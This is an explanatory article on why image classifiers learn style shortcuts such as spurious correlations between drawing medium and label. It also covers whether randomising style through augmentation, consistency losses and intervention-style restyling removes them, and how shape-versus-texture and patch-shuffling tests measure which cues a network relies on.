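# Does training on varied image styles stop vision models from learning shortcuts?

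## Style, content and shortcuts in image recognition

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network processes many pictures that people have already labelled, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to those labels. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should get from picture to label, so a network can score very well in ways its builders didn't intend.

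Suppose someone collects 1,000 pictures each of cats and dogs for a program that will tell them apart. Most of the cat pictures come from an illustration site and most of the dog pictures from phones, so 950 of the cats are drawings and 50 are photographs, and the numbers are reversed for dogs. The *content* of a picture is what it depicts, here the animal, and the label describes the content. The *style* is how the picture looks apart from its content: its texture, colour, contrast, lighting and medium. A *cue* is any property from which a program could predict the label, such as the shape of the muzzle or the presence of pencil lines. The rule "drawings are cats, photographs are dogs" is right for 95% of these pictures, though it uses no information about the animals.

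The link between drawings and cats is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but uses a cue that fails when conditions change. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world itself, such as water birds spending more time near water. Others, like the link between drawings and cats, come from how someone collected the pictures. Links between style and content are common in ordinary collections too. *Recognizing Image Style* (2013), which sorted 80,000 Flickr images into 20 visual styles, found that many of the "macro"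 close-ups showed flowers, insects or birds.

The survey bases its definition on *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training images. Shortcuts also work on new images from the same source, and fail only on images that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's demonstration, a small network was trained to separate stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. Similarly, if the person with the cats and dogs holds back 200 of their 2,000 pictures as a test, the style rule will score about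 95% on those too.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a more telling measure. The test pictures are split by label and cue into drawn cats, photographed cats, drawn dogs and photographed dogs, and the measure is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For the style rule it is zero, since the rule gets every photographed cat and every drawn dog wrong. Those pictures make up the *flipped group*, in which the shortcut cue points to the wrong label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a water bird on land. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The cue in Waterbirds is background, but the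 same design works for style. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (2023) altered the colour, contrast or blur of images in half of the classes with a chosen probability, used one minus that probability for the other half, and swapped the two probabilities at test time. At a probability of 0.95, this is the cat-and-dog problem with a test set made mostly of the flipped group.

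A *domain* is a group of images with a common source or look, such as sketches, one hospital's slides or one camera's pictures. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of convention. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted images into natural and stylistic by how much texture they kept, so a grainy or retro photograph could fall into either group.

### Why a network learns the style when the animal would do

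A rule based on the animal would be right every time, five percentage points more often than the style rule. Why does the model not learn that rule in training?

One reason networks learn shortcuts is that training reinforces any cue that lowers the error. A weight change that makes the output track pencil lines lowers the error on 95% of the pictures, and the error measure doesn't depend on which cue the network used. The other reason is that networks tend to learn easy cues first, which can hold back what they learn later. Researchers call the tendency to end up with the simplest rule that fits the data *simplicity bias*.

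Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, combined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle into one image. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Replacing the vehicle with a random one did not change their accuracy, although a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4%. A second experiment, on artificial data, is closer to the cats and dogs example. One simple cue predicted the label 95% of the time, and several complicated cues predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple cue and reached only about 95% accuracy. With that cue removed, the same networks learned the complicated ones and reached 100%.

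The networks may not ignore the harder cue completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the digit-and-vehicle pictures again, treated the top-ranked components of the trained networks as their most important features, and found that the networks do attend to the vehicle half. But a network may well contain information about a cue that hardly affects its answers.

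Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead distinguished how reliably a cue indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). They generated pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. When the circle's size made it four times as available as the square, a ResNet-18 relied on the circle even where the square was more predictive. Style is highly available because it covers the whole picture.

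Drawings and photographs also differ greatly in their raw statistics. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015) concluded that artwork and photographs of the same class of object differ more than photographs of different classes do. A photographed cat is therefore probably closer to a photographed dog than to a drawn cat on low-level measurements. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examined digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time and found that the two main directions of variation in the raw pixels mostly carried colour. Which features are easy to learn still depends on the data. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built artificial images on which networks first learned to recognise whichever class had the most distinctive pattern, even when that pattern consisted only of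 the finest detail.

Learning an easy cue leaves less training signal for learning a harder one. Under the usual training objective, each picture pushes on the network's output with a strength of one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start the network is guessing, so every picture pushes with strength 0.5. Once the network has learned the style rule, it is 95% confident that a drawing is a cat, so each drawn cat pushes with a strength of only 0.05. Most of the training set now has little effect, so the network learns little about muzzles. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later proved, for a simplified type of network, that strengthening one cue can weaken the final response to another.

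The style rule gets the 50 photographed cats wrong with 95% confidence, so each pushes with a strength of 0.95, and together they now push exactly as hard as the 950 drawn cats (47.5 for each group). *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this late pressure from the exceptions can be enough to move a capable model from style to content. But a large network can also relieve the pressure by memorising the exceptions one by one. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds result looks a lot like this. Their network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but still got 40% of new images in its worst group wrong.

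Theory also allows for both outcomes. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained on data where the true label depends on two inputs together and the shortcut is a single input. They proved that as exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare, accuracy tends to 100% on typical cases and to zero on exceptions, even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. For a fixed share of exceptions, they offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

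Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the whole trade-off into one sum. They treat a network as if it were choosing the shortest description of the training labels, where the cost is

*bits to describe the rule + number of images × extra bits per image to correct the rule's mistakes.*

A style rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per image, and a perfect content rule needs none. If the content rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down (a figure invented here for illustration), it takes fewer bits in total only beyond about 35,000 images, and the cat-and-dog collection has 2,000. If the style rule is right only 80% of the time, the threshold drops to about 14,000. Real networks are not ideal compressors, but in tests on coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that trained networks switched cues along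 the path the theory predicted.

### The remedy and three claims about it

The proposed remedy is to make style useless for predicting the label. If cats and dogs both appear as drawings, photographs, watercolours and woodcuts in the same proportions, the style no longer helps to predict the animal, which leaves the animal itself as the cue. *Style augmentation* does this by adding training images with an altered style and the original label. One method is *style transfer*, which gives an image the textures and colours of another while keeping its layout. Engineers who train on simulated scenes can vary the colours, textures and lighting at random, which is called *domain randomisation*, and a team with enough time can collect real pictures in many styles. Geirhos and colleagues list data augmentation and domain randomisation among the promising responses to shortcut learning. Whether the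 added styles break the link between style and label depends on how they are distributed across the labels.

Someone who reports that training on varied styles worked may mean that the model has stopped using the style cue, that it does better on images in new styles, or that it uses no shortcuts. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Because the style cue is known, a controlled experiment can test directly whether the model still uses it. The experimenter can redraw a photographed cat in pencil, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model's answer moves towards "cat". Another option is to score the model on photographed cats and drawn dogs. A good result applies only to the cue that the experimenter altered. Much of this evidence concerns texture, which networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely on heavily.

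Doing better in new styles, which researchers call *domain generalisation*, means scoring higher on domains that supplied no training images. A classifier trained on the enlarged cat-and-dog set might improve on embroidered animals because it has become better at finding ears in a rough outline, while still using pencil lines as a reason to choose "cat" in doubtful cases. Or it might ignore the difference between drawings and photographs entirely and still fail on embroidery, where ears look like nothing it was trained on. The new pictures can also contain the old shortcut. If the embroidered cats happen to have thin dark outlines, the classifier can get some of them right by using the style rule. Wang and colleagues found that when a test set from a different source still contains the cue a network relies on, the score can give an illusion of better generalisation.

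A claim that a model uses no shortcuts covers every cue in the pictures, including those nobody has thought of. If a training set has drawings of cats on blank paper and photographs of dogs on grass, redrawing the whole photographs in ink removes the difference in style, but the grass still distinguishes the dogs from the cats. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well. All three types of network they tried relied on colour far more than on the other cues. When colour varied at random and only the other cues predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size.

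Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of cars with two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car, and found that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. They note that worst-group accuracy is a poor guide when there are two cues, because it reflects only the pictures in which both mislead and so doesn't show which cue is responsible. They also found a cue in ImageNet that few people would have thought to test. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and stamping a similar mark on the test images cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Finding one such cue is enough to refute a claim that a model has no shortcuts, but passing a test rules out only the cue tested, and nobody can list every possible cue.

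## When randomising style breaks its link with the label

Style stops being a useful cue when knowing the style doesn't change the odds of the label. With *y* for the label and *e* for the style, the condition is

*p(y | e) = p(y)*,

and statisticians then call the two *independent*. The number of styles doesn't appear in it. Suppose the person with the cats and dogs turns the cats into 500 kinds of painting and the dogs into 500 other kinds. The collection now has a thousand styles and a stronger shortcut than before, because every style gives away the animal with certainty. Two styles are enough to make style worthless as a cue if half of the cats and half of the dogs are drawings and the rest are photographs.

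Randomising style can create the link between style and label that it is meant to remove. Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, examined networks that learn from simulated videos of moving objects without human labels. Given an early frame, the network must pick out the later frame of the same video from a batch of candidates. An earlier method gave the videos random textures and lighting but used the same look for the early and late frames of each video, so a network could match them by texture and ignore the objects. Rabinovitz and colleagues fixed this by rendering the later frame with a different random look.

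### Why a predictor gains nothing from a randomised style

Write *o(x, e)* for an image with content *x* and style *e*. Training on randomised styles means choosing the network *f* that minimises

*L(f) = E<sub>e</sub> E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y|x,e</sub> [ ℓ( f(o(x, e)), y ) ]*,

where *E* is an average over the variable beside it and *ℓ* is the penalty for a given output when the label is *y*. The averages over *e* and *x* are separate because the style is drawn without regard to the content.

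For a given content *x* and style *e*, the best output under the usual training penalty is the true probability of the label, *p(y | x, e)*. If the label is independent of the style once the content is known, this equals *p(y | x)*, which is the same for every style. A network that recognises the animal can therefore give the same answer for a drawn cat and a photographed one without increasing its penalty.

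The original cat-and-dog collection already meets that condition, though. If the animal is known to be a cat, the fact that the picture is a drawing adds no information about the label. But *x* and *e* are not independent in this collection. As long as most cats are drawings, the network can use style to help predict the label whenever it recognises the animal imperfectly, as every network does early in training. Randomising the style prevents this by making style independent of the animal.

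Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a classifier can rely on a shortcut that remains correlated with the label, even when the content fully determines the label. Each of their examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the label, another agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but scored below 40% on new data in which the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training of this kind tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin, and a cue with large values needs only a small weight, so the classifier relied mostly on the large number. It used the noise to fit the training examples where that number was wrong,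 much as the Waterbirds network memorised its exceptions.

With *x* and *e* independent, Rabinovitz and colleagues could prove that ignoring style is among the best options. They assume that the network adds up a content part and a style part before its last step:

*f = σ( W<sub>x</sub>φ<sub>x</sub>(x) + W<sub>e</sub>φ<sub>e</sub>(e) + b )*.

Any such network has a style on which its average loss is lowest. Fixing the style part at its value for that style gives a new network that ignores style. The new network's loss on every style equals the old network's loss on its best style, so its overall average loss is no higher. This step works only because the mix of contents and labels is the same in every style. The proof doesn't show that training will find the network that ignores style, and Rabinovitz and colleagues call the clean split into two parts idealistic.

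### Restyling as an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) explain the mechanism causally in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. In the cat-and-dog collection, a picture's source influences both which animal it shows and whether it is a drawing. The animal determines the shapes in the image, and the medium determines its colours and textures. Style and animal are correlated because they share a cause, so setting the style by coin toss, which causal theory calls an *intervention*, removes the correlation. A literal intervention requires new pictures. In Ilse and colleagues' example of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, someone would have to move a cow to a desert.

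Augmentation can simulate the intervention on existing pictures if

*aug( o(x, e) ) = o(x, e′)*,

with *e′* a randomly drawn style. In words, restyling the finished picture must give the picture that would have resulted if the new style had been there from the start. A filter that turns a photographed cat into a "drawing" but keeps the camera's soft background blur fails this condition, and a network could use the blur to tell that the picture was once a photograph.

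The condition holds almost exactly in one of their experiments, which sorted handwritten digits into two classes. The only shortcut was the digit's colour, which changing the hue randomises completely. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the domain, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained without these changes scored 17.1% on the test, while one trained with random changes of hue and position scored 74.1%. A rule based on shape could reach at most about 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

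In real datasets, nobody can check that an augmentation randomises every feature of the style. Ilse and colleagues tested partial coverage on artificial data in which five numbers came from the domain and five from the label. A model trained with noise added to all five domain numbers had the same error as one trained only on the label numbers. Adding noise to three or more domain numbers gave lower error than no augmentation, in some cases even when noise was also added to some of the label numbers.

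They also proposed testing an augmentation by training a second network to name the domain of each augmented image. If the augmentation has removed the style, this network should do poorly. For digits rotated by a different angle in each domain, random rotation cut its accuracy to 65%, while changes of colour left it above 98%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, each tried alone, worked much less well than rotation had on the digits. The second network still named the domain correctly about 96% of the time.

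Yet training with all four colour changes raised average accuracy on the left-out PACS domain from 67.1% to 74.9%, and accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%. The four together may hide more of the style than each does alone. The network generalised better to unseen domains, but it may still have used style.

Augmentations that alter an image's content can also reduce accuracy. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten of their augmentations, including rotations and vertical flips, PACS accuracy fell to 58.8%, well below training with no augmentation. Every label was still correct, since an upside-down horse is still a horse. But animals and people are usually upright, and networks use that to recognise them. Preserving the label is therefore not enough to make an augmentation suitable.

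### Separating content from style without labels

Under strong assumptions, pairs of augmented images are enough to separate content from style even when nobody supplies labels, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). They treat each image as the product of a list of numbers, some for content and the rest for style. The main assumptions are:

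- The process that turns the numbers into an image is smooth and reversible, so an image determines its content and style exactly.
- Every combination of content and style has some chance of occurring.
- Augmentation never changes the content numbers.
- Each style number has some chance of changing, and can take any value in a range around its old one.

An encoder *g*, a network that turns an image into a short code, then trains on pairs made of an image *o* and its augmented copy *o′*. The code has as many numbers as there are content numbers, and training minimises

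*E ‖ g(o) − g(o′) ‖² − H( g(o) )*,

where *H* is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how widely they spread. At the minimum, the code contains all of the content and nothing else. If the code depended on some style number, that number would change in some pairs and the two codes would differ, which the first term penalises. The first term alone would also be satisfied by an encoder that gives every image the same code. The second term rules that out, and the codes can spread as widely as possible only if they use all of the content.

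The theorem allows style to depend on content in the original data, so it covers a collection in which 95% of the cats are drawings, but not one in which all of them are. In simulations, the codes predicted content almost perfectly whether or not style depended on it. When style did depend on content, the codes also predicted style fairly well (an *R²* of 0.80, where 1 is perfect), because content then carries information about style.

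Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tried the method on rendered scenes with seven classes of object, where some of the assumptions fail. When they changed the hues inside the renderer and re-rendered the scene, a simple classifier could read the object's class from the code perfectly. When they distorted the colours of the finished image, the classifier's score dropped to 0.42. They suggest that the distortion produces colour combinations the renderer never would, and that the encoder may store whatever stays constant in those combinations instead of the class. Random cropping alone gave 0.28 or less, because crops leave the background colour unchanged and the encoder used the code to store that colour. Cropping and colour distortion together gave 0.97 or more.

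The size of the code also matters. In the simulations, a code that was too short lost part of the content, and one that was too long also stored some style. In practice, users rarely know how many numbers are needed to describe the content.

This theorem's most important limitation for shortcut learning is that it defines content as whatever the augmentation never changes. If the collector restyles the dogs but leaves the grass beneath them unchanged, the grass counts as content, and a perfect encoder will keep it.

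### Restyling only part of the collection

Suppose the collector restyles a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the 2,000 pictures, tossing a coin for each to decide whether it becomes a drawing or a photograph. Assume for now that the results are indistinguishable from real drawings and photographs. The style rule is right for half of the restyled pictures and for 95% of the untouched ones, so style and label agree in a share

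*0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.95 − 0.45q*

of the collection. The *log-odds* of agreement, the natural logarithm of the agreeing share divided by the disagreeing share, measure how strongly the style points to a label.

| Fraction restyled (*q*) | Pictures restyled | Style agrees with label | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1,600 | 59% | 0.36 |
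| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 0 |

Restyling half of the pictures leaves much of the link between style and label in place. In the simplified linear model in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), cues are independent of one another within each class. With unlimited data, the trained classifier adds or subtracts each cue's log-odds, and the sign of the total determines its answer.

From this we can work out what happens on the flipped group, where style points to the wrong label. Suppose the animal's shape, as far as the network can make it out, indicates the right label 70% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.85. At *q* = 0.5, style outweighs shape (0.97 against 0.85), and the classifier gets photographed cats wrong even when the shape points to "cat". At *q* = 0.8, shape easily outweighs style. The two cues are equally reliable at about *q* = 0.56, and above that shape outweighs style. If shape were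 right 90% of the time, restyling just over a ninth of the pictures would be enough for it to outweigh style.

So accuracy on the flipped group can recover well before the shortcut is gone. At *q* = 0.8 the classifier is still slightly biased towards "dog" on every photograph, and this bias can change its answer when a second misleading cue also favours "dog".

The table assumes that content is an imperfect cue. Alavi also analyses the opposite case, in which content determines every training label and there is no noise. Long training then brings the weight on style to zero if the data contain both pictures that follow the style rule and pictures that break it, however few. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the shortcut survived even though a tenth of the examples broke the rule, because the 298 noise numbers gave the classifier another way to fit the exceptions. Photographs contain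 plenty of incidental detail that a network can memorise, so it seems unwise to rely on a few exceptions to remove the shortcut.

Randomising the cue in every training image is safer, and it works in deep networks when the edits are exact. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added cues, including a colour tint, that each matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was zero, but it rose to 70.9% when all four cues were randomised in every training image. This was close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

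### When the new styles are recognisable

Now suppose the collector turns half of the pictures into paintings and chooses each painting style without regard to the animal, so the painting style doesn't help predict the label. The other 1,000 pictures are unchanged, with 950 following the old rule and 50 breaking it. A network can distinguish paintings from drawings and photographs, so it can learn to use the animal in paintings and the style everywhere else. On the unchanged pictures, the log-odds are still 2.94, not 0.97.

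Average accuracy doesn't show this. A rule that predicts the label from style, and guesses on paintings, is right for 72.5% of the whole collection, the same as when the collector restyled half of the pictures as ordinary drawings and photographs. But style now provides about 0.36 bits of information about the label per picture, compared with 0.15 before. Raising *q* to 0.8 leaves 400 pictures untouched, and the link is just as strong on those. It disappears only at *q* = 1, when every picture is restyled.

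The paintings may still help, because classifying them requires a network to learn something about muzzles and ears, which it may also apply to photographs. But the training loss doesn't penalise the style rule where that rule still works.

The same problem arises when someone adds computer-generated images to fill the gaps in a dataset. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) illustrate this with water birds and land birds. Adding generated pictures of land birds on water and water birds on land can balance the overall numbers. But most of the generated pictures with water then show land birds, while most of the real ones show water birds. Image generators leave faint traces that a network can detect, so "water, generated" becomes a cue for land birds and "water, real" a cue for water birds. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added images can make the label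 independent of the combination of background and image source, because adding images does not change the real ones, in which the background still predicts the type of bird.

To fix this, Qraitem and colleagues keep the two kinds of image apart, training first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. With the same amount of generated data, this beat mixed training by more than ten percentage points on a dataset of faces in which the spurious link held for 95% of images. The result fits the explanation, but two-stage training also changes other things, such as which images the network processes last. Qraitem and colleagues note that the second stage can teach the bias again, so they recommend combining that stage with methods that give more weight to rare groups.

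### Adding a consistency loss

Ordinary augmentation penalises only wrong labels, so a network can treat a drawn cat and a painted copy of the same cat quite differently as long as both answers are good enough. A *consistency loss* adds a penalty for the difference itself:

*total loss = classification loss + λ × disagreement between the outputs for an image and its restyled copies*.

In the version by Umakantha, Semedo and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, each image has two restyled copies. The network outputs three sets of class probabilities, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, with mean *m*, and the disagreement is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

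*⅓ [ KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m) + KL(p₃‖m) ]*,

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They set *λ* to 12.

This penalises the strategy that is still possible when the paintings are recognisable. Suppose a network that relies on style alone gives a drawn cat a 95% probability of being a cat, and gives two painted copies 50% each. The classification loss on the drawing is only 0.05, so ordinary training would change the network little. The disagreement is about 0.12, which becomes a penalty of 1.43 when multiplied by *λ*. The network could avoid the penalty by giving every picture the same answer, but its classification loss would then be high. To keep both low, it has to base its answer on something that the drawing and the paintings share. That should be the animal, though it could also be the blank paper behind it, or traces of pencil that the restyling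 failed to remove.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, proved that for linear regression, adding a consistency penalty uses data more efficiently than ordinary training on the same augmented examples. The penalty also improved results in their experiments on a standard set of small photographs. Umakantha and colleagues found that its effect depended on the type of network. They trained on ImageNet and took each new style from another randomly chosen training image. The penalty raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, a network that compares all patches of an image with one another, under every augmentation they tried. For ResNet-50, it helped with some augmentations and hurt with others. These tests measured general accuracy and did not deliberately tie any style to a label, so they provide little evidence about shortcuts.

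Alavi tested the term against known shortcuts, and it made almost no difference when every training image had an exact edit. Worst-group accuracy was 93.5% without the term and 94.2% with it on Waterbirds, and 94.1% without and 93.9% with it on a set of car pictures with two shortcuts. The term has less to add here because there are no unedited images left on which the shortcut still works.

In a variant of Waterbirds, Alavi let 10% of the edits paste in a bird of the other class while keeping the original label. The consistency loss then lowered worst-group accuracy from 96.9% to 85.9%, because it trains the network to give a land bird and a water bird the same answer. Yang and colleagues had found that consistency keeps its advantage even when augmentation changes the label, but they analysed that case only for linear regression and didn't look at the worst group. A restyling method that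 sometimes paints over the animal is therefore riskier with a consistency loss than without one.

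## Testing which cues a model relies on

Restyling changes what a network can learn, but ordinary test accuracy doesn't show what it did learn, because the style rule scores 95% on new pictures from the same sources. More useful tests remove a cue or make it contradict another one. Many of the scores are hard to interpret on their own, so it helps to compare a network trained on the original pictures with one trained on the restyled pictures.

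### Setting shape against texture

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture from pictures of objects, leaving only silhouettes or outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but perhaps only because the photographs they were trained on included nothing like a silhouette. So the researchers made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

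They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and the bottle textures showed many bottles together. They replaced any source picture that any of the four networks under test misclassified. For each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, they drew five random pairs of source pictures and used style transfer to put the texture on the object, which gave 1,280 images. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture belonged to the same category and so did not conflict.

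The score is

*shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)*,

and answers that match neither category don't count. Ten people, who saw each image briefly and then clicked on one of 16 icons, had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people had instructions to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias.

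Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any of their 1,000 labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so the ratio left out about three quarters of their answers. Kim and colleagues found that people had trouble too, especially with the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, volunteers' agreement with one another was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

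A network's shape bias can therefore rise because the network has become worse at recognizing textures. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they stored ResNet weights with fewer and fewer bits. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while shape bias rose. Anyone comparing a network before and after restyling should report the shape and texture counts separately.

The test also measures something slightly different from a style shortcut. Skin texture is a real property of an elephant, while pencil lines come only from how a cat was drawn. A cat-and-dog classifier could prefer the outline of the animal to the texture of its fur, score well on shape bias, and still treat pencil lines as evidence for "cat". Detecting this shortcut requires images in which the animal and the medium suggest different labels, such as pencil drawings of dogs.

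### Does preferring texture mean relying on it?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the test on three grounds. The textures also contain colours and pieces of shape, as when a texture made of chairs includes parts of chairs. Style transfer covers the background with texture too, so texture fills more of the image than the shape does. And the icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network that picks texture when the cues disagree might not need texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

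They measured reliance by suppressing one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A bilateral filter weakens texture by smoothing surfaces while mostly keeping strong edges. Converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

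| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with weakened texture but only 28% on images with disrupted local shape. A modern training recipe raised accuracy retention on the disrupted images to 62% without changing the architecture, which Burgert and colleagues suggest is due to stronger augmentation and longer training. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people. By contrast, networks trained on medical images mostly depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended heavily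 on texture, so a result on ImageNet is a poor guide to which cues a network for tissue slides will use.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. But the two treatments may not have done equal damage. In their checks, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture they measured, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Those percentages come from different scales, so they can't establish which treatment was harsher. Part of the drop to 28% may reflect greater damage to the image.

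Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

*1 − J<sub>altered</sub> ÷ J<sub>original</sub>*,

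which is zero if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They blurred pictures to suppress texture and smoothly warped them to suppress shape, at many strengths, and compared accuracy where the damage was similar. All five CNNs they tested lost more from the blur than from the warping, so the texture reliance came back.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues changed the treatments as well as matching their strength. Ordinary blur also weakens edges. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, it left 66% of the measured shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Smooth warping leaves intact many small parts that a 6 × 6 shuffle would cut in two. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the treatments, networks and measurements they chose.

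Several widely used CNNs favor texture over shape on the images used by Geirhos and colleagues, but the size of that preference depends on the images. Using cleaner pictures of shapes and textures, and scoring by how highly the correct label ranks among all labels, Kim and colleagues measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. It is still unclear which cue CNNs rely on most in ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture preference to the ImageNet training data rather than to CNNs themselves, and showed that the same ResNet-50 could learn to prefer shape. Later work words its claims more carefully. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026), which raised the shape bias of image classifiers, describes the result as a shift of preference and not as a strict reduction in texture reliance.

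Someone testing a remedy can avoid most of this dispute, because they only need to know whether the remedy makes a network depend less on the suspect cue. They can find out by running the same test on networks trained with and without the remedy. This doesn't require putting shape and texture on a common scale to decide which one a network depends on more.

### Shuffling patches

Patch shuffling is easy to run on almost any dataset. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, cut pictures into grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 and rearranged the pieces at random. This keeps most of the local texture but destroys the layout of the object, so a network that depends on layout should lose more accuracy than one that depends on texture. They scored only pictures that every network had classified correctly when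 whole, because otherwise a generally weaker network would have looked more dependent on shape than it was.

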